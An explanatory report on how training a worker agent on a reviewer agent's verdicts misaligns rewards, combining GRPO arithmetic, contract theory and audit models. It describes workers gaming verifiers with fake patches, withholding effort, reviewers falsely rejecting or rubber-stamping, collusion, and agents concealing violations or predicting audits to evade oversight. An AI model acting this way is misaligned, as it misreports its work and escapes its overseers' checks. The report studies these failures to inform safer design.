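# Reward misalignment when one AI agent's acceptance determines another's reward

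## How one agent's acceptance comes to set another agent's reward

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers often have one agent do the work and another decide whether to accept it. If they also train the working agent, and treat its work as a success only when the checking agent accepts it, the checking agent's decision sets the working agent's reward. The reward then encourages work that the checking agent will accept, even when it isn't the correct work the developers want. Reward misalignment is this kind of gap between what a reward encourages and what developers want. The size of the gap depends on how well the checking agent judges the work and on what that agent gains from accepting or rejecting it.

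### A coding agent and a reviewing agent

In software development, for example, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a patch as a pull request, and someone else approves it before it enters the main copy of the code. Agents can now fill both roles. In August 2026, the code-hosting platform GitHub (2026) announced that its reviewing agent could automatically review pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let the reviewing agent submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and a new commit to the pull request cancels the approval.

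There is little data on how often agents already approve code. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) counted 263 merges into the main branch at one fintech startup during two weeks of October 2026, excluding those by automated dependency bots. In 71 of them (27%), a coding agent submitted the only approval through the technical lead's account. Some of these approvals passed on a decision the lead had already made, but no record shows which ones, so the figure is a better measure of who submitted approvals than of who made the decisions. Monperrus's position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for letting an agent's sign-off replace human approval for most changes.

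Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and a coding agent writes a patch to stop it. The coding agent is the worker. A second agent, the reviewer, reads the patch, perhaps runs some tests, and accepts or rejects it. This decision is the verdict. (Papers also call the worker a solver, prover or generator, and the reviewer a verifier, critic or judge.) The ground truth is whether the patch stops the double charge, which someone has to establish independently of the reviewer, for instance with tests that neither agent has seen. The reviewer makes a false acceptance if it accepts a patch that doesn't work, and a false rejection if it rejects one that does. The worker's reward is acceptance-dependent if the worker receives it only, or mainly, when the reviewer accepts.

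### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The procedure may check the attempt against a known answer or, if the attempt is a program, run it on test cases. DeepSeek-AI used both kinds of check in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and its model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward may instead be another model's verdict, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, in which case it includes that model's mistakes and the algorithm cannot discount them. Shao and colleagues observed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that existing methods rely fully on the reward signal, even though nobody can guarantee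 its accuracy on very complex tasks. They cited a dataset of maths solutions in which about 20% of the labels were wrong, although trained annotators had labelled it carefully.

The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes as widely used for training models to reason. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage, a term that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as how much better an action is than the average one in the same situation. In the standard version,

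advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. Each group contains 64 attempts in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and eight in *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which trained a team of agents to solve maths problems and to check and correct the solutions.

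If the reviewer accepts six of a group of eight patches for the double-charging bug, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted patch has an advantage of about 0.58 and each rejected patch about −1.73. If the bug is harder, all eight patches are wrong, and the reviewer catches seven of them, the one false acceptance has an advantage of about 2.65, more than four times that of an accepted patch on the easier bug. If the reviewer rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the worker learns nothing from the task, which is one reason learning can stop. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* leaves this step out because its rewards vary continuously, and dividing by a small standard deviation can turn trivial differences into large updates.

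### Reward, memory and instruction

A verdict can also influence a worker without changing the model's weights, if developers keep the reviewer's comments where the worker will read them later. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, build a product of about a million lines of code, none written by hand. The team turned review comments into documentation or tooling in the code repository for Codex to use on later tasks. Anthropic described a shorter-lived form of memory in a 2026 engineering post on long-running applications. An evaluator agent graded a generator agent's work on several criteria, and if any grade fell below that criterion's hard threshold, the generator received detailed criticism and tried again.

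Developers can also tell the worker to pass review. Lopopolo's team instructed Codex to request reviews from other agents, respond to the feedback, and repeat "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". Humans could also review the pull requests but weren't required to.

An instruction to satisfy the reviewers gives an agent a reason to seek approval during one task, and a trick that wins approval is lost when the session ends unless something stores it. Under training, the same trick can become a habit that the agent carries into every later task. An experiment that uses only instructions is therefore weak evidence about what training would do, though it can show which tricks a model can use. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed the public material on Codex and on Anthropic's Claude Code. That material describes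 how these products run many agents in parallel but does not disclose whether coordination between agents is a target of training, so it does not establish that the companies train their products on reviewers' verdicts.

### How often work gets accepted

Three probabilities are enough for a simple model of review. Let q be the chance that a piece of work is correct, a the chance that the reviewer accepts work that is incorrect (the false acceptance rate), and b the chance that it rejects work that is correct (the false rejection rate). Accepted work is either correct work that escaped a false rejection or incorrect work that slipped through, so

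chance of acceptance = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

With q = 0.8, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. The total is close to the 80% of work that is correct, even though the reviewer makes errors in both directions. Out of 100 patches, it accepts 72 good ones and 4 bad ones, and rejects 16 bad ones and 8 good ones. One in 19 accepted patches is faulty, and a third of the rejected patches are correct.

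A worker whose reward depends on acceptance can raise its 0.76 chance of acceptance by writing correct patches more often, which increases q, or by writing faulty patches that look right to this reviewer, which increases a. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the chance to 0.83, while raising a from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts it only to 0.78, so the worker gains more from better work if both changes are equally easy to make. On hard tasks, the reverse can be true. If q is 0.2, the chance of acceptance starts at 0.34 and rises to 0.41 if q increases by 0.1, or to 0.42 if a does. The difference is tiny, but on a hard task, increasing q by 0.1 may be much more difficult than increasing a by the same amount.

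The reviewer's a and b may change once it has a reward of its own, though everything above treats them as fixed.

### Four ways to pay a reviewer

A reviewer could earn points for the team's final outcome, for faults found, for work passed, or for agreement with ground truth. The table applies each of these four rules to the same 100 patches, of which 80 are correct, and compares a careful reviewer (a = 0.2, b = 0.1) with one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. The team-outcome scores assume that another agent tries to repair every rejected patch, fixes half of the faulty ones, and breaks none of the good ones.

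| The reviewer earns a point for each | Careful reviewer | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Error that the rule invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct final result of the team | 88 | 80 | 90 | False rejection if a repair follows; false acceptance if none does |
| patch in which it reports a fault | 24 | 0 | 100 | False rejection |
| patch it passes | 76 | 100 | 0 | False acceptance |
| verdict that agrees with ground truth | 88 | 80 | 20 | Neither at these rates; false acceptance if nearly all work is correct |

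A reviewer rewarded for finding faults has an incentive to report too many, and one rewarded for passing work has an incentive to pass too much. A common alternative is a shared reward, which gives every agent in the team the same score for the final result. This looks safer because all the agents are rewarded for the same result, but the behaviour it encourages in a reviewer depends heavily on what happens after the verdict. If a later agent repairs rejected work without spoiling any that was already correct, rejecting everything earns slightly more than careful review. Liu and colleagues describe a single case of this kind: a solver produces a correct solution, the verifier wrongly reports an error, and a corrector still arrives at a correct answer, so a reward for the final answer reinforces the verifier's mistake. The incentive reverses if rejected patches are lost and faulty deliveries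 carry no penalty. A careful reviewer's team then delivers 72 correct patches, while the team of a reviewer that accepts everything delivers 80. With a penalty of one point for each faulty delivery, the careful reviewer's team scores higher, at 68 against 60.

Liu and colleagues replaced the shared reward with role-specific rewards. The solver and the corrector are rewarded for matching a reference answer, and the verifier for correctly judging whether the solution it is given matches. This is a form of decoupling, because neither the verdict nor the later outcome decides an agent's reward. However, it requires a reference answer, which is available for maths exercises but not for most patches to working software.

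Even a reward for agreeing with ground truth can favour a reviewer that does not check the work. If 95 of every 100 patches are correct, a reviewer that accepts everything agrees with the truth 95 times, while the careful reviewer in the table does so 89.5 times on average. The mix of work that a reviewer sees in training therefore matters. Liu and colleagues compared ways of choosing this mix and found that preferentially giving the verifier incorrect solutions produced clearly better error detection than drawing solutions at random or balancing correct and incorrect ones.

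*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into three classes: miscoordination among agents with the same goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion among agents whose cooperation is unwanted. The reward rule partly determines which class of failure arises. Agents that share a reward still have to coordinate, and the paper lists credit assignment, or working out whose action deserves the reward, under miscoordination. Rewarding the reviewer for finding faults sets it against the worker, a conflict of interest familiar from economic studies of hierarchies. If the reviewer is instead rewarded for the work it passes, both agents have a reason to let faults through.

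### The failures that can follow

Both reviewers and workers can withhold. A reviewer withholds when it refuses to accept work that deserves acceptance, which raises b. A high b does not prove withholding, because a reviewer that misreads good code also raises b. A fair test changes what the reviewer earns, keeps the model and tasks the same, and measures whether b changes. A worker withholds when it holds back work or effort. Zhang's survey calls this free-riding and lists it as the main risk of a shared reward, where one agent contributes almost nothing and gets the same credit as the rest.

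A system stalls when nothing gets accepted. Work is no longer completed or, as in the group of eight rejected patches, learning stops. Designers can make a stalled system return an answer anyway. In the system of Liu and colleagues, if no candidate passes the check, the final solution is the one the verifier has most often marked correct. The team therefore always delivers a solution, even though in those cases it has failed the team's own check.

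Unsupported acceptance means accepting work without the evidence needed to judge it. Anthropic's evaluator came close to this in early runs, when it tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. It also found real problems, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work anyway, a failure less easily explained by missing evidence. Several rounds of changes to its prompt made its grading reasonable. Nothing in that set-up rewarded the evaluator for passing work, so a reviewer's leniency is not by itself a sign of a bad incentive.

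The worker's counterpart is verifier gaming, in which it produces output that wins acceptance without doing the task. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its training on reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. It did use them for general tasks, where no rule could score the answers, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to exploitation again. Zhang adds a variant in which the reviewer changes too. A worker and reviewer from the same family of models may both drift in the same direction until the verdict carries no information. The acceptance rate can climb as it would if the work were improving, so only a comparison with ground truth can distinguish the two cases.

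## Economic theory of a reviewer who controls another's pay

Economic models of workplaces in which one person's judgment decides another's pay long predate the use of AI agents in both roles. The basic difficulty, which economists call moral hazard, is that the worker chooses how much effort to make and the employer cannot observe that choice. In some of these models the employer reviews the work, and in others it hires a supervisor to do so. The distinction matters because an employer saves money by refusing to pay, while a supervisor usually doesn't.

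### Teams that share one payment

A shared reward invites free-riding, for a reason that Holmstrom set out in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, several people contribute effort to one product. Outsiders can see only the total output, so pay can depend on nothing else, and the members' shares always add up to that output. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, writes this last condition, called budget balance, as

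s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x for every output x,

where sᵢ(x) is what member i receives.

Suppose a worker and a reviewer can each make an effort that costs 3 and adds 4 to the value of a patch. Together they would add 8 at a cost of 6. If they split the value equally, each gets back only 2 of the 4 it adds, so neither makes the effort. Unequal shares don't solve this, because each agent needs three quarters of the value it adds to break even, and they cannot both receive three quarters of the same total. The requirement is stricter when effort can vary continuously, because each agent then makes the efficient effort only if it receives the full value of the last bit it contributes. Shares that add up to the total value cannot give that to both agents.

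Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider administer payments that don't always add up to the output. In the example, the outsider could pay each agent 4 if output reaches 8 and nothing otherwise. Each agent then gains 1 by working if the other works too. But if either expects the other to shirk, its own effort would earn nothing, so it is also stable for neither to work. The outsider also has an incentive to undermine the scheme, because it keeps nothing when both agents work but keeps 4 when one shirks. It could secretly offer one agent 2 to shirk, and that agent would accept because it gains only 1 by working. Eswaran and Kotwal raised this objection in 1984.

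Later papers changed Holmstrom's assumptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the outsider's contract doesn't generally produce efficient effort when team members dislike risk. He found that a contract that punishes everyone except one member after a poor result can succeed in more cases than any other balanced contract. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a balanced contract can almost always achieve efficiency when the number of output dimensions is greater than the team's total number of effort dimensions divided by one less than the number of members. A worker and a reviewer with one kind of effort each would therefore need at least three separately measured outputs, so a single score for the final result doesn't meet this condition.

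Developers who train AI agents don't have to balance a budget, because reward is a number and they can give every agent full credit for the same success. In the example, each agent would get the whole 4 that its effort adds, and both would work. Holmstrom's explanation of free-riding therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary shared reward. Zhang's survey may still be right that such rewards lead to free-riding, but for other reasons. For instance, a penalty on long outputs discourages effort, and training may fail to detect what one agent contributed to a team's score. Holmstrom's explanation does apply if agents divide a fixed payment among themselves.

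### Work done before the terms are settled

A worker can also hold back effort because it expects poor terms later, a problem economists call hold-up. In Grossman and Hart's 1986 theory of ownership, two parties cannot write a contract that covers everything that might happen. One of them invests in something useful mainly within their relationship, and they bargain over the gain afterwards. Suppose a worker spends 6 on adapting its tools to one client's system, which makes its work worth 10 more to that client and nothing extra to anyone else. The worker has already spent the 6 when they bargain, so an equal split of the 10 gives it 5 and it loses 1 overall. A worker that foresees this doesn't invest, although the investment would have produced a net gain of 4.

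Hold-up can occur even when everyone judges quality correctly and reports it honestly. Grossman and Hart's remedy is to choose who owns the assets. The owner controls every use of them that the contract leaves open, and so bargains from a stronger position. Giving ownership to one party encourages that party to invest but can discourage the other from investing.

Lee's *Relational Contracts in Moral Hazard with Subjective Performance Measures* models a farming case where hold-up and judgments of quality occur together. A grower must invest before agreeing on a contract with a processor, who has all the bargaining power and evaluates performance subjectively. In the best contract that both will keep to voluntarily, the processor motivates the grower by continuing the relationship after good performance.

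A coding agent inside one developer's system doesn't buy its own tools or bargain over its reward, so little of this theory applies to it directly. A company that adapts its agent to a client's private acceptance test is in much the same position as the grower. The nearest equivalent in training is a reviewer that raises its standard after the worker has done the work, which lowers the return on careful work. The worker will learn to put in less effort as a result only if training also penalizes effort in some way.

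### A reviewer who keeps what it does not pay

The clearest prediction that a reviewer will withhold approval of good work comes from models of subjective evaluation, in which an employer judges the work privately and no court can verify the judgment. *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) extended the standard model of employment to this case. Suppose an employer promises a bonus of 4 for a good patch and keeps the patch whatever it decides. After receiving a good patch, the employer can call it bad and save 4. A worker who foresees this has no reason to put in the effort to write a good patch.

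Reputation could restrain the employer, but within a single transaction the contract has to remove the motive to reject good work. It can do this by making the employer pay 4 whatever the verdict, with the money going to a third party after a rejection. It cannot go back to the employer, who would again profit from rejecting good work, or to the worker, who would earn the bonus for bad work. Lang (2023) cites MacLeod's conclusion that no budget-balancing contract can elicit subjective information, and notes that Malcomson (1984) and Carmichael (1989) had already recognized the need for third-party payments.

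Fixing the total loses money because honest reviewers make mistakes. Suppose effort costs the worker 1 and always produces a correct patch, while shirking always produces a faulty one. The careful reviewer from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of faulty ones. Effort therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 0.7, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43, to cover the effort. Even if the worker always makes the effort, a tenth of these bonuses go to the third party, an average loss of 0.14 per patch. If the reviewer instead accepts 70% of correct patches and 40% of faulty ones, the minimum bonus rises to 3.33 and the average loss to 1, as much as the effort itself costs. MacLeod found that under the best contract, pay differs less between good and bad evaluations than it would if outsiders could verify performance.

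The worker's opinion can make the employer's report more reliable. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) explains that a subjective evaluation contract specifies, for each pair of reports, what the worker receives and what the worker costs the firm, and that these amounts can differ. MacLeod and Tan, in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, describe an "authority contract" in which the employer reports first and the worker then responds. The worker's pay depends only on the employer's information, and the worker's information is used to punish an untruthful employer, so the worker gains nothing by objecting falsely. This works only if the worker knows something about the quality of the work, and a model that is confident in faulty patches would often object to correct rejections. Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation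 Revisited*, found that if the worker dislikes risk and the employer's information is relatively more precise, the worker's pay should depend on the employer's signal alone.

In a long relationship, termination can replace the payment to a third party. Levin's 2003 work includes contracts of this type among relational contracts, which the parties keep because they value future dealings. An employer that must dismiss a worker after a bad evaluation loses the worker's future output, so it gains less by lying. However, some good workers lose their jobs through honest mistakes. *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) derives a similar contract for work that only the employer can evaluate. In this model, the worker earns more than they could elsewhere, reports are pass or fail, and the threat of termination is the only incentive to work.

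*Moral Hazard and Target Budgets* (Ishiguro and Yasuda, 2018) studies another arrangement, in which an employer fixes a total wage budget and divides it among several workers. The employer then saves nothing by rejecting one worker, and no money has to leave the firm. But each worker may gain when a colleague is rejected, and the workers have a reason to agree to put in less effort.

AI reviewers do not ordinarily keep the reward that a worker fails to earn. Under a role-specific reward for accuracy, a rejected worker loses a point but the reviewer does not gain one, so the reviewer lacks MacLeod's motive for false rejection. Developers create that motive if they reward the reviewer for every reported fault, or if they give it a spending budget and let it count the unspent part as profit. Fixing the total paid out removes the motive to underspend, and it requires no expensive payment to a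 third party, because withholding a training reward burns no money. However, a reviewer that earns the same whatever it decides also has no reason to check the work, and if checking takes any effort, it does best to issue a verdict without looking.

### Deals between a reviewer and a worker

A supervisor hired by an employer may cooperate with the worker against the employer. Tirole studied this case in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published version 1986). In his model, the supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about how productive the worker is. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot invent it, and can make a secret deal with the worker. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organisation.

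Suppose a reviewer finds a failing test that would cost the worker a bonus of 4. The worker will pay up to 4 for the reviewer's silence, so the employer has to offer the reviewer at least 4 to reveal the test. The earlier finding was that rewarding fault reports leads to too many of them, but a high reward doesn't produce false reports here because Tirole's supervisor cannot fabricate evidence. A failing test that the developer can run again comes close to this assumption, as long as the test is valid. A written opinion is not verifiable in this way, so a reviewer paid for negative opinions could reject good work or threaten to do so.

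The worker and supervisor can also make a deal before the inspection. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), the worker may pay the supervisor not to monitor, so that no evidence exists to suppress. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the employer can ignore this possibility if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. Audit records may show a check that found a fault if the supervisor suppressed evidence, but would show acceptance without supporting evidence if the supervisor agreed not to look.

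Most AI agents cannot pay each other bribes, but agents that repeatedly review each other could trade approvals instead. Later experiments on mutual approval test this possibility. A reviewer that earns a point for every patch it passes already has an incentive to approve patches without such a trade.

### How often a reviewer checks

Even an honest reviewer has to decide whether a check is worthwhile. Economists model this decision as an inspection game. Suppose effort lowers the worker's payoff by 1 and acceptance raises it by 4. Checking lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1, and accepting bad work lowers it by 5. Work is good if the worker makes an effort and bad if it shirks, and a check always reveals which. The reviewer accepts whatever it doesn't check.

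No outcome is stable if the reviewer and the worker each stick to one action. If the reviewer always checks, the worker always makes the effort, so checking is a waste. But once the reviewer stops checking, the worker shirks, and checking becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, each side randomizes between its two actions at a rate that makes the other indifferent between its own two.

Let c be the probability that the reviewer checks and s the probability that the worker shirks. A worker that makes the effort earns 4 − 1 = 3, and one that shirks earns 4(1 − c) on average. These are equal when c = 1/4. The reviewer loses 1 if it checks and 5s on average if it doesn't, and these are equal when s = 1/5. The reviewer therefore checks a quarter of the work, the worker shirks a fifth of the time, and 15% of all submissions are bad work that the reviewer accepts.

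A higher bonus gives the worker more to lose but doesn't reduce shirking, because the probability of shirking, s, depends only on the reviewer's costs. If acceptance pays 8, a check with probability 1/8 is enough to deter the worker, so the reviewer checks half as often. The worker shirks as much as before, so more bad work gets through.

| Change to the game | Probability of a check | Probability of shirking | Bad work accepted, as a share of all work |
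|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/5 | 15% |
| Acceptance pays the worker 8 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 17.5% |
| Accepted bad work costs the reviewer 10 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 7.5% |
| A check costs 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 7.5% |
| A check finds only half of the bad work | 1/2 | 2/5 | 30% |

Workers shirk less when checks cost less or false acceptance causes a larger loss, because the reviewer is then willing to check even when less of the work is bad. The accuracy of a check matters even more than the table suggests, because if a check finds less than a quarter of the bad work, a bonus of 4 cannot make effort worthwhile even when the reviewer checks everything, so the worker always shirks.

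The equilibrium also depends on the reviewer deciding each time whether to check. If a developer commits the reviewer to checking slightly more than a quarter of the work, the worker always makes the effort, and the reviewer's average cost falls from 1 to just over 0.25. Without that commitment, the reviewer would stop checking because it would never find anything wrong. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how a principal can design audits to verify claims and penalise false ones in areas such as social services and credit. AI developers can impose a checking rate in code, which is probably easier than getting a human supervisor to keep up inspections that never find a fault.

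A fine makes rarer checks possible. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives a general condition. If cheating gains G when it escapes detection and loses R when someone catches it, honesty is at least as good when the probability of detection is

p ≥ G / (G + R).

In the game above, shirking saves the worker 1 if it succeeds and leaves it 3 worse off if it fails, so the break-even detection probability is again 1/4. To deter shirking, the loss must be at least 9 times the gain at a detection probability of 1/10, and 19 times at 1/20. Secret retries raise the requirement sharply. If an agent can make five independent attempts and needs only one to escape detection, a detection rate of 1/10 requires a loss at least 99,999 times the gain. A worker that can resubmit the same bad patch to fresh copies of a reviewer is in a similar position, unless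 the system keeps a record of earlier rejections.

Deterring bad work doesn't always produce good work. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models agents that can make real improvements or fake the features an automated decision depends on. If honest improvement costs the agent more than it is worth to them, effective audits make the agent drop out rather than improve. In the inspection game, a worker whose effort costs 5 for a bonus of 4 would quit once checks made shirking unprofitable.

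Extra checks can also cause delays. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, found that when regulators invest only partially in monitoring, they can create congestion instead of deterrence. When people have little time to review what an AI system flags, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection. A review pipeline with the same bottleneck could stall even if both the worker and the reviewer had good incentives.

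### Audits of agents that can conceal

A worker in the inspection game cannot hide bad work from a check. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), a working paper that has not gone through peer review, models an agent that can. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal. The provider, the company responsible for the agent, commits in advance to a lottery over evaluators and also chooses the size of the sanctions and the agent's training objective. The agent understands the scoring rules and knows the lottery's odds.

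Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can make authorised behaviour the best choice for every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive concealment, the agent must be unable to learn the result of the audit lottery before it acts, and the provider must be able to impose sanctions greater than the loss of the task's reward.

The audit rate needed to deter a violation depends on the agent's best method of concealment. For each method, including no concealment, we can divide the net gain from the violation by the probability that an audit still detects it. The lowest audit rate that deters the agent is the largest of these ratios divided by the sanction. Suppose a violation gains 2 and an audit always detects it without concealment, but spending 0.5 on concealment cuts the detection rate to 10%. The ratio is 2 without concealment and 1.5/0.1 = 15 with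 it. Deterrence then requires auditing 15% of the work if the sanction is 100, and 1.5% if it is 1,000. But if the same 0.5 removes all the evidence, audits never detect the violation, and no sanction or audit rate deters it.

The condition about learning the lottery result matters most when audits are rare and severe. Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 to learn whether an audit will happen, and then commits the violation only when none will. It gains 2(1 − p) − 0.5 on average, where p is the audit rate, so deterrence requires p to be at least 75%. The size of the sanction doesn't matter because the agent never risks it. Gans and Holden show more generally that the audit rate has a minimum that larger sanctions cannot lower.

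Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that continue to break the rules conceal more, so the chance of catching them can fall and the harm they do to others can rise. A drop in detected violations therefore doesn't necessarily mean that misconduct has fallen by the same amount.

A provider that controls an AI agent's objective avoids limits that employers face. An employer cannot fine workers more than they own, and it must compensate them for risk or they won't take the job. An AI provider can set a sanction of any size, so it needs fewer audits. According to Gans and Holden, this control does not solve the problems of altered evidence or an agent that discovers the audit schedule. They add that a stated sanction may not change how the agent ranks its actions. Concealment may also require no sacrifice from the agent if it uses the provider's resources.

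Some tasks have no authorised solution. If stopping earns nothing and a caught agent loses only the task's reward, an unauthorised attempt that takes no effort is never worse than stopping. Suppose a coding agent can't fix the double-charging bug and can either report this or submit a patch that only appears to work. If acceptance earns a bonus of 4 points and detection only forfeits that bonus, the fake patch has a positive expected reward unless detection is certain. If an honest report earned 1 point, stopping would be at least as good once the chance of detection reached 75%. Gans and Holden recommend credit for stopping as one way to deter violations when agents can erase the evidence, though a developer would also have to ensure that agents didn't give up on tasks they could complete. They use their conditions to explain the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the sanction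 was too small and that the provider had fixed its grader in advance.

### Fines, exit and copies of one model

The absence of a wealth limit helps only if training responds to the size of a fine, and standard GRPO can prevent that. Suppose one of eight attempts cheats and the other seven all have the same score. If the cheating attempt escapes detection and scores higher than the rest, its advantage is about 2.65, however large its lead. If an audit catches it and gives it the lowest score, its advantage is about −2.65, whether the fine is 10 points or 10,000, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the fine. When audits catch one cheat in ten, cheating has an average advantage of about 2.12 in such groups, so training makes it more common.

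This follows from the formula for one type of group, but its practical importance depends on how training forms the groups. The size of a fine can matter when several attempts involve cheating and an audit catches only some of them. It also matters in versions of the algorithm that don't divide by the standard deviation. A developer who wants rare audits with large fines would have to check that the training algorithm preserves the effect of a fine's size.

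Removing the wealth limit also affects theories of collusion. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) study people who work in sequence, share information that their employer lacks, and can collude. These people have limited liability, so the employer can penalise them only up to a certain amount, and how gains are divided among them therefore affects what the employer can achieve. If AI agents' rewards can fall without limit, the division no longer matters for that reason, but the agents would still share information that the developer lacks.

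Human workers can also leave. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (Holmstrom, 1999) treats the right to exit as both an incentive and a restraint on the abuse of power. A reviewer that keeps rejecting good work would eventually drive human workers away, but an AI worker stays unless a developer intervenes. AI workers also face no direct equivalent of the threat of dismissal that supports Levin's contracts. Developers can end an episode early to cut off later rewards, but this affects training only if the agent could have earned rewards in the remaining steps.

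Economic models usually treat the reviewer and worker as separate people with separate information, but two copies of one AI model may make the same mistakes without colluding. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses a hypothetical agent that checks purchase orders against invoices and delivery receipts. In the example, an audit team adds a second agent from the same model family, which repeats the work using logs that someone with access to the host system could alter. On the paper's scale of independence, this arrangement scores zero, the same as an agent that reports on itself. The example is an argument about what evidence could reveal and does not measure how often such agents miss faults.

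Copies may also be bad at choosing at random what to check. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes tests in which models had to pick about 1% of requests at random for review but followed rules instead. A worker built from the same model might be able to predict those rules, which would violate the condition that it cannot learn which work will be audited. The developer can avoid this by using a random number generator outside the model and hiding its output from the worker until the work is finished.

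Ivanov and colleagues studied whether agents can learn good contracts for themselves. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one agent learned what payments to offer while another learned how to act in response. They proved that an idealised version of their procedure converges to an equilibrium in which neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour at any stage, and they tested a practical version in simple games. The payments depended on observable outcomes, so the paying agent could not save money by misreporting the quality of the work. The result doesn't cover the case in MacLeod's model, where the payer is also the only judge. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh treat the broader question of what institutions such agents might need as an open problem for economists.

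## What learning theory predicts when reward passes through a verdict

The economic models mostly assume that both parties know the terms they face and choose the best response, but an AI model in training doesn't have to know anything about its reward. What it learns depends on which attempts it happens to make and how the reviewer scores them, and the reviewer may be learning too.

### How errors in the verdict weaken the reward

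The earlier formula for the chance of acceptance can be rearranged to show what a worker gains from better work. If q is the chance that the work is correct, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate, then

chance of acceptance = a + q(1 − a − b).

A worker that gets everything wrong is still accepted at rate a, and any increase in q raises the acceptance rate by only 1 − a − b times as much. For the careful reviewer with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.7, so 10 more correct patches in every 100 bring 7 more acceptances. If a + b = 1, the multiplier is zero and better work earns no extra reward. This happens when the reviewer accepts everything (a = 1, b = 0), rejects everything (a = 0, b = 1) or tosses a coin. If a + b is greater than 1, the reviewer accepts faulty work more often than correct work, and training makes the worker worse.

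Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this relation assuming that the error rates are the same for every task and answer, and that among equally correct answers the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to anything else about the answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what the relation implies for a whole run of GRPO, using a simplified model that ignores the luck involved in drawing a small group of attempts. In this model, the direction of learning depends on the sign of 1 − a − b, known in statistics as Youden's index. If the index is positive, the share of wrong attempts shrinks towards zero. If it is negative, wrong attempts take over, and at exactly zero there is no systematic change. As long as the index stays positive, random errors in the verdict would thus affect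 how long training takes but not where it ends. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

Under GRPO, the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect attempts equals the index divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. For patches that are correct 80% of the time, the gap is 2.5 with a perfect reviewer and about 1.64 with the careful reviewer. Rad and colleagues estimate that an index of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. False rejections slow learning most late in training. In the model, once the worker is nearly always right, cutting its remaining errors to a tenth multiplies the total training needed by about 3.2 if the reviewer never rejects correct work, but by 10 if it sometimes does,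 because most of its rejections at that stage are mistakes.

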